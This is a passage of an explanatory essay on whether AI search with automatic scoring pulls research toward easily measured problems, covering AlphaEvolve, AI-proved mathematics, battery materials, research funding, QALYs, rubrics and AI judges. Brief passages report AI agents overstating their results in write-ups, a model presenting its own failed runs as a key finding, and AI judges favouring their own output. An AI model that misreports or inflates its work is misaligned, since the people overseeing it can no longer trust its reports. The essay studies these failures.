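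If mathematicians left their field, the effect on hard-to-score work would depend partly on which jobs they took. Becoming a schoolteacher would move a mathematician toward such work, but joining a trading firm would not, because performance there is even easier to score than in mathematics.

In the economic models with a low elasticity of substitution, people who leave scored work take up the unscored work that has become more valuable. In mathematics, the people who prove theorems often also do the unscored work of figuring out what the theorems mean, explaining them to others and deciding which questions deserve attention.

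Suppose a department has ten mathematicians who each spend 60% of their time on scored work (proofs) and 40% on unscored work (understanding and explaining). AI then takes over much of the proving, and the university keeps only five mathematicians, who now spend 70% of their time on the unscored work. That work has fallen from the equivalent of four full-time people to three and a half, just when there are far more theorems to understand. Yet the share of time spent on scored work has halved, from 60% to 30%, which looks like the opposite of a bias toward metrics.

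## Where AI search with automatic scoring has been applied and funded

Google developed AlphaEvolve and was its first large user. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering problems that Google gave it, all involving parts of the company's computing system that run constantly, so even small improvements add up.

### Google's data centres and chips

A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of one resource and still has plenty of another. A machine with ten idle processor cores but no free memory can't take another job, and engineers call its idle cores stranded. Google's scheduling system, Borg, decides which machine gets each job. AlphaEvolve found this formula for ranking the machines that could take one:

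score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the number of cores the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Higher scores are better. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory, three machines might compare like this:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 8 cores, 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
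| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine ranks last because the job would take half of its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory. A few more jobs like that would use up the cores and leave the rest of the memory unusable. The third machine ranks above the first because it has more room.

The search scored candidate formulas in a simulator of Google's data centres, using records of past jobs and machines. Engineers then tested the resulting formula on newer records that the search had not used, and deployed it across the whole fleet. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

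The formula does not account for how urgent a job is, whose job it is or how much electricity the machine uses. Borg can handle some of these separately, because it first rules out unsuitable machines and also weighs other objectives. The formula does not obviously make the system less resilient, since stranded cores could not have served as a reserve. A hospital would be wrong to treat every empty bed as waste in the same way, because it needs some of those beds in an epidemic.

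Google's engineers also considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. They preferred AlphaEvolve's formula partly because people can read it, debug it and predict what it will do, all qualities that are hard to score. But the formula also performed better, so the choice doesn't show how much performance they would have given up for those qualities.

The other three problems had similarly narrow objectives:

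| Problem | What the search optimized | Result | What the objective left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Google's Gemini models | Running time of one matrix-multiplication routine | Routine 23% faster on average, total training time 1% shorter | The other steps in training |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Chip area and power use | A simpler circuit without some unnecessary bits | Whether later design tools would find the same saving |
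| Attention, a central calculation in language models | Running time | 32% faster, and 15% faster for the steps around it | Whether the code was correct on every possible input |

The objective for the training routine was very close to the goal, because the search could change only how the routine divided up its work and so couldn't gain speed by giving wrong answers. Judging by the two percentages, the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time, and a 100-day run would now finish one day sooner.

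The chip result was less valuable than its score suggested, because other design tools independently found the same fix at a later stage. In the attention problem, automatic tests compared the new code with the old only on random inputs, so human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs.

Google spends so much on computing that it has good reason to work on all four problems, and its engineers were working on problems like these before AlphaEvolve existed. The results show that scored search can be valuable, but they don't show whether Google neglected other work to get them.

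### Mathematics in late 2026

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering the best upper bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On another problem, it showed that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries, so people with good judgement thought those problems worth trying.

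All of these problems came with a number that could be improved step by step, but by late 2026 AI no longer needed one. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

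This differs from the search loop described earlier because nobody had to write an evaluator to tell promising attempts from poor ones. Someone can check at the end whether a proof is correct. AI search in mathematics can therefore take on many questions that would have failed Google's test for AlphaEvolve, which requires a numerical measure of progress.

Using AI to work on mathematics problems is also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress.

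### Were the problems minor?

Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. These results would be weak evidence of where research is going if AI could solve only problems that mathematicians had never cared much about. Leech and colleagues also count 90 results on problems from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that language models produced by comparing problems in pairs. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking isn't an expert consensus.

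Even so, the ranking allows a rough comparison. OpenAI's model made progress on 18% of these 500 problems if it was given all of them, and on a higher share if it was given fewer. The rate was about 8% on the rest of the 4,000. So the model did better on the problems that look most important, perhaps partly because OpenAI tried harder on famous ones. Leech and colleagues note that the best-known result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

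That result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing slice at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

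*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that soon after, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The same post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

AI also did more than solve problems that a single example could settle. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and it is often easy to check. Leech and colleagues report that 21% of OpenAI's results used counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder estimates that counterexamples account for a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

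The claim that AI takes on only minor problems is therefore wrong for mathematics. But all of these counts cover only questions that someone has already stated precisely, so a third of the most-discussed problems should not be read as a third of what mathematicians want to know. Much of mathematics consists of finding the right definitions or noticing that two subjects are about the same thing, and this work may have no open problem attached to it until it is nearly finished.

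In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes with some sarcasm that people now look for a problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, then paste it into a language model with a few words of encouragement. Anderson calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". The problems on such a list may be important, but AI reaches them first because somebody has written them down. If that continues, a mathematician who wants to save a good question for a student has a reason not to publish it.

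The lists could also help mathematicians see which problems deserve their time, if quick work disposes of the minor ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Erdős and sometimes works out what an ambiguous one should mean. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

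### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would catch.

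Lean can certify that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that it is the statement they meant. Xena gives a two-line example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it could pass, which would alert the author. An error that made the theorem easier would be harder to notice, because the computer might prove the wrong statement.

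In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that Xena discusses, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who counted papers with Lean code would overestimate how many main theorems a computer had checked.

Reading the statement of a machine-checked theorem can be a large job in itself. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the most exotic groups, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved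 it. Even in mathematics, where checking is easiest, one step needs human judgement, and AI proofs are adding to that work.

A checker also can't determine whether a true statement was worth proving. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that the vast majority would teach mathematicians nothing. He fears that AI is using up the good problems faster than people can find more. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water.

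The website Left to Solve gets around this difficulty only in part. It lists 57,410 open problems for anyone's AI agents to attempt, and "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts". The site's founders still chose which collections to draw on, and those collections include prize problems long recognized as important. But the founders could include only conjectures that they could state exactly, and they had written only 1,939 of the listed problems, about 3%, in Lean.

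The size of an improvement can also be a poor guide to its importance. One of OpenAI's results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. With *n* data points, the standard method takes time proportional to *n* · log *n*. The new one replaces log *n* with its 0.9999999999999th power. Even if each step took as long as in the standard method, the saving on a billion points would be about a hundredth of a single step. An evaluator that measured speed on real data would not detect this. Mathematicians care about the result because they had not known whether any method could beat *n* · log *n*.

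Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use that method soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks it would be foolish to dismiss them for that reason. He argues that if human mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find further uses for them, some practical. If he is right, the value of the proofs depends heavily on people understanding them, which no checker measures. OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results by AI. This is a small example of easily scored work drawing money toward unscored work, though OpenAI also had a reason to placate mathematicians who disliked how it had released the results.

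### Seconds, hours and months

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long researchers wait for an answer in mathematics and in materials science. A proof assistant such as Lean can accept a proof or report an error within seconds. A standard quantum-mechanical simulation of a material takes hours and gives only a proxy for the material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result.

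With illustrative times for each, the number of checks that fit into a year, one after another, would be:

| Check | Time for each | Checks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A short proof in Lean | 10 seconds | about 3 million |
| A simulation of a material | 6 hours | 1,460 |
| An attempt to make the material | 3 months | 4 |

The contrast is smaller for long proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Laboratories with enough staff and equipment can also run many experiments at once. Still, a search that uses each result to choose the next step can take millions of steps in one field and four in another.

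*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives figures for the resulting backlog. Google DeepMind's GNoME system found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and outside researchers had synthesized 736 of them, about one in 3,000. Most of the rest may not be worth making, but someone has to choose which to try, and a laboratory is likely to start by ranking them on a property that a simulation can calculate.

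Materials science is a better place than mathematics to look for bias toward problems with easy metrics, because a simulated crystal can score very well and still be impossible to make. A proof that passes checking is valid, even if mathematicians disagree about whether the theorem matters.

### A better battery

Bisht and colleagues use solid-state batteries as their main example. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, charged lithium atoms (ions) travel through a liquid called the electrolyte. A solid electrolyte could make the battery safer and let it store more energy. It must let ions through easily, a property called ionic conductivity. It must also stay stable where it touches the electrodes and be possible to manufacture in large quantities. Ideally, it would be recyclable.

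Bisht and colleagues argue that no single, easily computed quantity covers all of this. Conductivity comes closest. A program such as MatterGen, which proposes new materials with user-specified properties, could immediately search for high conductivity, but it can't determine whether conductivity most needs improving. Scientists have to decide that before they start, and the search results depend on their decision.

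Maximizing conductivity made sense when solid electrolytes conducted poorly, but since 2011 chemists have known of solids that conduct about as well as liquid electrolytes. Suppose a battery needs a conductivity of 5, in some unit. One material reaches 12 but reacts with the electrode, and another reaches 6 and doesn't react. A search that maximizes conductivity will select the first, although the extra conductivity is useless if the battery soon fails. Scientists could avoid this by requiring a conductivity of at least 5 and searching for stability, provided they had a usable score for it.

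Manufacturability and ease of recycling, unlike fairness, are hard to measure mainly because the measurements are slow, so better simulations might reduce a bias toward conductivity. But simulations may not settle how much performance to give up for a battery that is easier to recycle, because carmakers, drivers and people who live near waste sites may never agree.

Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly from such examples that the use of AI in science today "seems almost entirely technology-push". In *technology-push*, a term from the study of innovation, researchers start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it, rather than starting from a need and looking for whatever will meet it (*demand-pull*). They connect this pattern with the McNamara fallacy, the habit of ignoring what one can't measure.

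OpenAI's October release is an example of technology-push. The company had a model that could prove theorems and gave it thousands to prove. Aaronson quotes a protest from a group called the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people mocked the protest, and Aaronson asks whether anyone would have said the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who filled notebooks with identities that nobody had requested. Pure mathematics has always included work that nobody asked for, so technology-push is not necessarily a loss there.

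Google's scheduling formula looks much more like demand-pull. The company was running short of computing capacity, stranded resources were a known waste, and engineers already had a formula they wanted to improve. The solid-electrolyte example is also less one-sided than the general claim, because Bisht and colleagues say that scientists must judge which bottleneck is most limiting before they turn to AI. The "almost entirely" in the general claim therefore goes beyond the evidence. Their main statistical support, the *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues, doesn't establish cause.

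In their own experiment, they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers tended to converge. They worry that in battery research, models would keep suggesting well-known families of electrolyte, such as LLZO, and overlook unfamiliar chemistry. A related danger is that if many laboratories asked AI which material to try, they could all end up searching the same familiar options, even if each had a sensible objective.

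A good score can also hide a lack of understanding. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately, although the forces it inferred bore little resemblance to Newton's. The model would be good enough for someone who needed only the planets' positions, but a physicist would learn almost nothing from it about why planets move as they do.

### What funders ask for

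Bisht and colleagues name the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) among the public bodies now directing resources toward autonomous AI researchers.

The department's programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI. The order required the energy secretary to list at least 20 challenges of national importance that the mission had the potential to address, in fields such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. An important problem that AI could not help with would not qualify. That is natural for an AI programme, but it makes the list a poor guide to what the department considers most important overall.

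The department has said it wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, but science has no agreed measure of either. If officials count papers or patents, they will reward work that produces them, and AI can already produce papers very quickly. They could instead assess whether fusion or critical materials had come closer to practical use. That would be slower and more open to dispute, but it would better reflect why those challenges were chosen.

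ARIA invited proposals for AI scientists, systems that can form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, and learn from the result. It chose 12 of the 245 proposals it received, with about £500,000 for each over nine months. By the end, each team is expected to show that its system has found something new, not just that it scores well on a benchmark. Many of the projects involve laboratory work, so ARIA is funding some research with slower feedback than purely computational search. But nine months allows only about three rounds of a three-month experiment, so the deadline favours questions that an automated laboratory can answer in days.

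Philanthropic money has also gone to problems with automatic scoring. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported a collection of unsolved mathematical problems run by the research group Epoch AI. A problem is included only if a computer program can check any proposed solution. One problem, about fairness, is whether an elected committee can always be chosen so that no large enough group of voters would do better by claiming its share of the seats for other candidates. Mathematicians could include it because they had first agreed on a definition of fairness for this one setting. A single grant for a benchmark is weak evidence about the rest of what Schmidt Sciences funds.

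It is harder to tell whether such money is new. An executive order can't create funds, so the Genesis Mission depends on money from Congress, and other research may or may not lose funding as a result. ARIA roughly doubled its planned spending on AI scientists after seeing how many good proposals it had. Because the government sets ARIA's budget in advance, the extra money must have come from unallocated funds or from something else ARIA could have supported.

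The difference matters for any study of how budgets have shifted. Imagine a funder with $100 million a year that spends $20 million on scored problems and $80 million on everything else, and then adds $10 million for AI search:

| | Scored problems | Everything else | Share for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $20 million | $80 million | 80% |
| With $10 million of new money | $30 million | $80 million | 73% |
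| With $10 million moved from other work | $30 million | $70 million | 70% |

The shares in the last two rows are nearly the same, but funding for unscored work falls only in the last row. Researchers would therefore need the amounts as well as the shares. They would also have to read the proposals, because a chemist who hears that a funder likes AI may add a paragraph about it to a project that was going ahead anyway. The budget would then appear to have shifted even though the science had not changed.

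Even when funding for AI search is additional, it can draw people away from work that isn't scored automatically. A university that wins a grant for AI search may fill the posts with scientists who were studying something else, and the funder's accounts would not show that move.

Funders could also pay to make more problems suitable for AI. Channing and Ghosh say that problems without good data, clear metrics and repeatable experiments often need substantial investment before AI can help. They argue that universities tend to undervalue the people who build datasets and infrastructure, although a good dataset may remain useful for decades, while most models are soon replaced by slightly better ones. A funder that chose only projects ready for AI would keep passing over the problems that most need this investment.

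## Attempts to score what is hard to score

The pull toward problems with easy metrics would matter less if institutions could score hard-to-measure values without distorting them. Health economists began trying to do this for quality of life half a century ago, and newer attempts that use AI face some of the same difficulties.

### The quality-adjusted life year

A health service may have to choose between a measles vaccine and a treatment for hepatitis. It can count the cases of measles or liver failure that each would prevent, but those counts have no common unit. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) provides one. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the early 1970s, when researchers wanted an index of the quality of health care. Using QALYs to compare the costs and benefits of treatments was proposed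 in 1977 and became more common in the 1990s.

A year in perfect health is worth 1 QALY, and being dead is worth 0. Other states of health usually get a weight between the two, and

QALYs = weight × years

Ten years at a quality weight of 0.7 count as seven healthy years. The weights come from people's answers to questions about trade-offs. Someone who thinks seven healthy years would be as good as ten years with a certain condition gives that condition a weight of 0.7. Because interviewing people this way takes time, researchers often give patients a standard questionnaire and convert the answers into a weight, using trade-offs that a sample of the public has already made.

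If a health service counted only years of life, a drug that relieved pain without prolonging life would be worth nothing. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) also count quality of life, so a drug that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains two QALYs, as many as a drug that adds two years of perfect health. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, uses QALYs to judge value for money. In 2024 its limit was around £30,000 per QALY, according to *Fair Funding Decisions*.

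The arithmetic behind quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) depends on assumptions that many people don't share. It assumes that a person who would give up three years out of ten to be healthy would also give up three months out of ten months. It also gives a QALY the same value whoever receives it, which sounds fair but leads to the best-known objection to the method.

Suppose two drugs each prolong life by ten years and cost £250,000 per patient. The first treats people who are otherwise healthy, so each QALY costs £25,000. The second treats people with a lasting disability that gives each year a weight of 0.7, so each QALY costs about £35,700. Only the first drug meets a limit of £30,000 per QALY. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* describes this as "double jeopardy", since people who already have worse health also get lower priority for treatment. The National Council on Disability, a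 US federal agency that advises on disability policy, made a similar case in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) and urged Congress to ban the use of QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes.

ICER, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, replied that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves or harms their quality of life, and that dropping the measure would mean ignoring their experience. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* treats the problem as philosophical rather than practical, because the evidence suggests that decision makers mostly don't use cost-effectiveness analysis in a discriminatory way. If so, that is partly because people consider the number before deciding whether to act on it. The National Council on Disability itself acknowledges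 that insurers treat QALYs as one kind of evidence among several. If an AI search maximized QALYs, nobody could make exceptions until it had finished.

Economists have tried to fix the measure. ICER developed a version that counts every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* objects that this version still relies on the same questionnaires, one of which asks whether patients can perform their "usual activities". Someone whose illness has restricted them for years may have no trouble with the few things they usually do. They would then seem nearly healthy, with little to gain from treatment. Turner and colleagues describe other fixes, including extra weight for severe illness and analyses that show how gains are divided between social groups.

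Each repair requires a judgement about how much extra weight to give. The QALY made quality of life scorable, but choosing the weights still involves disagreement about whose benefit matters most. This is better than a committee that never explains its decisions, because people can read the weights and object to them, as disability groups have done.

### Rubrics

The usual way to get an AI system to grade open-ended work is to write a rubric, which breaks one large judgement into small items that a model can check. Developers use rubrics to test models and also to train them. For training, the process goes roughly like this:

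1. People who know the work write the items and give each one a weight.
2. The model in training produces several answers to the same request.
3. A second model checks every answer against every item.
4. A program adds the weights of the items that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result is the answer's reward.
5. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards.

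A hospital could use this method to improve letters that explain a diagnosis. Its rubric might give 5 points for stating the diagnosis correctly, 3 for explaining what happens next, 2 for plain language and 2 for naming someone to call. A letter that gets everything right except the diagnosis would earn 7 points, while one that gets only the diagnosis right would earn 5, so training would favour the dangerous letter. The hospital can prevent this by giving no points to a letter with the wrong diagnosis. It is harder to prevent letters that meet all four criteria but frighten the patient, because someone has to anticipate the problem and describe what makes a letter frightening.

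Epoch AI has used rubrics to test whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the rubric items (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work involving judgement. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% may come mostly from the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments.

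In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric that gave points for stating a key finding, whether or not the finding was real, would have rewarded the mistake.

Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step.

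### Tournaments between ideas

Nobody can write a complete rubric for a good scientific hypothesis, but it may be easier to say which of two is better. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans, relies on such comparisons. Language models generate the hypotheses, and a model judges them in pairs. Each hypothesis has a rating, calculated like a chess player's, that rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. The system then refines the leading hypotheses and adds the new versions to the comparisons.

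In this kind of rating, the expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. If the ratings are equal, E is 0.5. The winner then gains *K* · (1 − E) points, where *K* sets how fast ratings change, and the loser loses the same number. With *K* at 32, a win against an equal is worth 16 points. A win against a hypothesis rated 200 points lower is worth only about 8, because the judge was expected to prefer the stronger one anyway.

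A tournament could in principle score anything that a model can compare, including two explanations of a diagnosis or two bus timetables. But the rating measures only how often the model picks an option over others, so its usefulness depends on how well the model compares them.

Some recent evidence on AI's judgement is impressive. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 unpublished papers, including qualitative ones, for which well-paid experts had written 134 reviews. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared each expert review with the AI review of the same paper, in both orders. When it could also see the paper, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs blind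 and also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The human judgements covered only ten pairs, but the human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who responded to a survey had rated theirs highly. If AI can criticize a paper this well, an institution could get cheap, useful advice on work that has no metric. But choosing which untested idea deserves a year of someone's time is a different skill from finding a paper's weaknesses, and the largest test of it was much less encouraging.

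### Thousands of scientists as a check on AI judges

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reports on an audit that began with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle that each paper addressed, with enough background to understand it, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses to solve it. Each paper's author then received five of these hypotheses, rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

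The team gave three AI judges the same instructions and scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, so the best accounted for about 12% of the variation. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores hardly helped. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), a preference the scientists' ratings did not support. Bao and colleagues warn that if automated judges replace experts, assessments of AI-generated science may become systematically optimistic.

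A tournament avoids part of this problem, since a judge that rates everything 7 out of 9 still has to choose between two ideas. When judges compared hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 53 to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the team rephrased the question without altering its meaning. Suppose a judge picks the better idea 60% of the time, and eight ideas enter a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win three times, so its chance of winning overall is about 22%, compared with 12.5% if the judge chose at random. Running each comparison five times and taking the majority would raise the chance to about 32% if the judge's errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a bias toward confident prose, for example, would affect all five comparisons.

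Bao and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model on the scientists' own preferences. Given two biology hypotheses, the model correctly predicted which one a scientist would rate as more novel 69% of the time, more probable 67% of the time, and more feasible 62% of the time. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another 61% of the time, though that was a different task. So some scientific taste can be turned into a score. But the scientists' taste was cautious. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how probable it seemed as on how novel it was, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own work. A model that copied their preferences perfectly would also copy this caution, and an automated search could then apply it to thousands of ideas.

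The audit's judges were models from 2025, which are much weaker than those available by the end of 2026. The audit also didn't test the co-scientist's repeated rounds of criticism and revision, and the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Newer models might judge better, but there are signs that capability alone won't make them fair. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased toward their own output, and were sometimes more biased.

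Epoch AI found the same kind of preference in stronger models when it repeated its test in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to stay with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Staff graded the results by hand and scored GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. An institution choosing between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference, because the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

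King and Worthington guarded against self-preference by using a judge from a different company. This helps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a taste rather than because they are right. A judge that reads only a written report can also be misled if the report is too favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Anyone with the measured gains could see this, but a hard-to-score project has no such measurements to check a write-up against.

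In a search loop, the judge also selects which ideas survive to the next round. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that anything the judge doesn't explicitly look for, such as evidence from failed studies, can disappear from the search even if nobody wanted to remove it. Over many rounds, a small bias that would hardly matter in one review could determine what the system finds.

### Keeping the trade-offs visible

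Rubrics and tournaments both end in one number. Another approach is to keep several scores apart and let people choose between the results. Suppose a search has found five bus timetables and scored each on two things that passengers want to be low, the average journey time and the journey time in the worst-served neighbourhood:

| Timetable | Average journey | Worst-served neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
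| A | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
| B | 32 minutes | 50 minutes |
| C | 33 minutes | 55 minutes |
| D | 36 minutes | 45 minutes |
| E | 34 minutes | 49 minutes |

The agency can discard C, because B is better on both counts. No other timetable beats A, B, D or E on both counts, so choosing among them involves a trade-off. Engineers call this set the Pareto frontier. As the search continues, the search program adds each new timetable that nothing in the set beats on both counts and removes any that the new one beats on both.

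The alternative is to combine the two scores into a weighted average before the search starts. A wins if the average journey gets 95% of the weight, B wins at 80%, and D wins at 50%. E never wins, whatever the weights, because B or D always has a better total. A council might reasonably prefer E as a compromise, but would probably never see it if the search used a weighted average.

AlphaEvolve can keep a frontier of this kind, but Google Cloud advises customers to start with a single objective because it is simpler to understand and correct.

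Frontiers become less useful as objectives multiply, because one option is less likely to beat another on all of them. If 1,000 candidates had random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be on the frontier with two objectives and about 157 with five. A committee can discuss seven timetables, but it would need some way to shorten a list of 157, most obviously another score.

Searches that pursue several scores at once can work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to retrain a model to correct faults such as deceiving or flattering users. For each of ten faults, the agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks together without making the model less capable. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on a benchmark that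 the agents had not used. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these faults with problems such as how to supervise AI on work that people can't reliably judge, which may matter more as AI improves. Adding more metrics therefore improved the search on measurable safety problems but did not extend it to problems without metrics.

Similarly, the worst-served neighbourhood is in the table only because somebody chose to measure it. People also still make the final choice from a frontier, and they may reject what they are offered, as Boston's parents did with their schools' new hours.

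### The case for leaving some things unscored

Many qualitative researchers, who study people's experiences through interviews and observation, doubt that better scores would solve the problem. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, argue that such research depends on context, contradiction and the researcher's own point of view, which scoring systems tend to treat as noise. They want AI tools made for interpretation, and point to early examples that suggest follow-up interview questions or propose passage labels that a researcher can accept or reject. They think computer scientists have neglected such tools partly because nobody can say clearly what success would look like. That would be a selection effect among the people who build AI, but Beltoft and Galke argue for it from the literature rather than measuring it.

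A patient who has just received bad news may tell an interviewer that the doctor was "fine". A program that scores satisfaction will count this as mildly positive. An interviewer who noticed a long pause may conclude that the patient was being polite, and a better program might notice the pause too. But after twenty conversations, the interviewer may realize that satisfaction was the wrong thing to ask about, and that patients mostly wanted to know who would be with them when they next saw the doctor. The interviewer can then change the question, whereas a score requires someone to fix it beforehand.

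Beltoft and Galke are particularly worried about researchers who save money by interviewing a language model instead of people. A model trained on text up to 2020 might generate a confident answer that Danes have a favourable view of the United States, regardless of what has happened since. The answer would be fluent and easy to analyse, but it would contain only what Danes had already written down.

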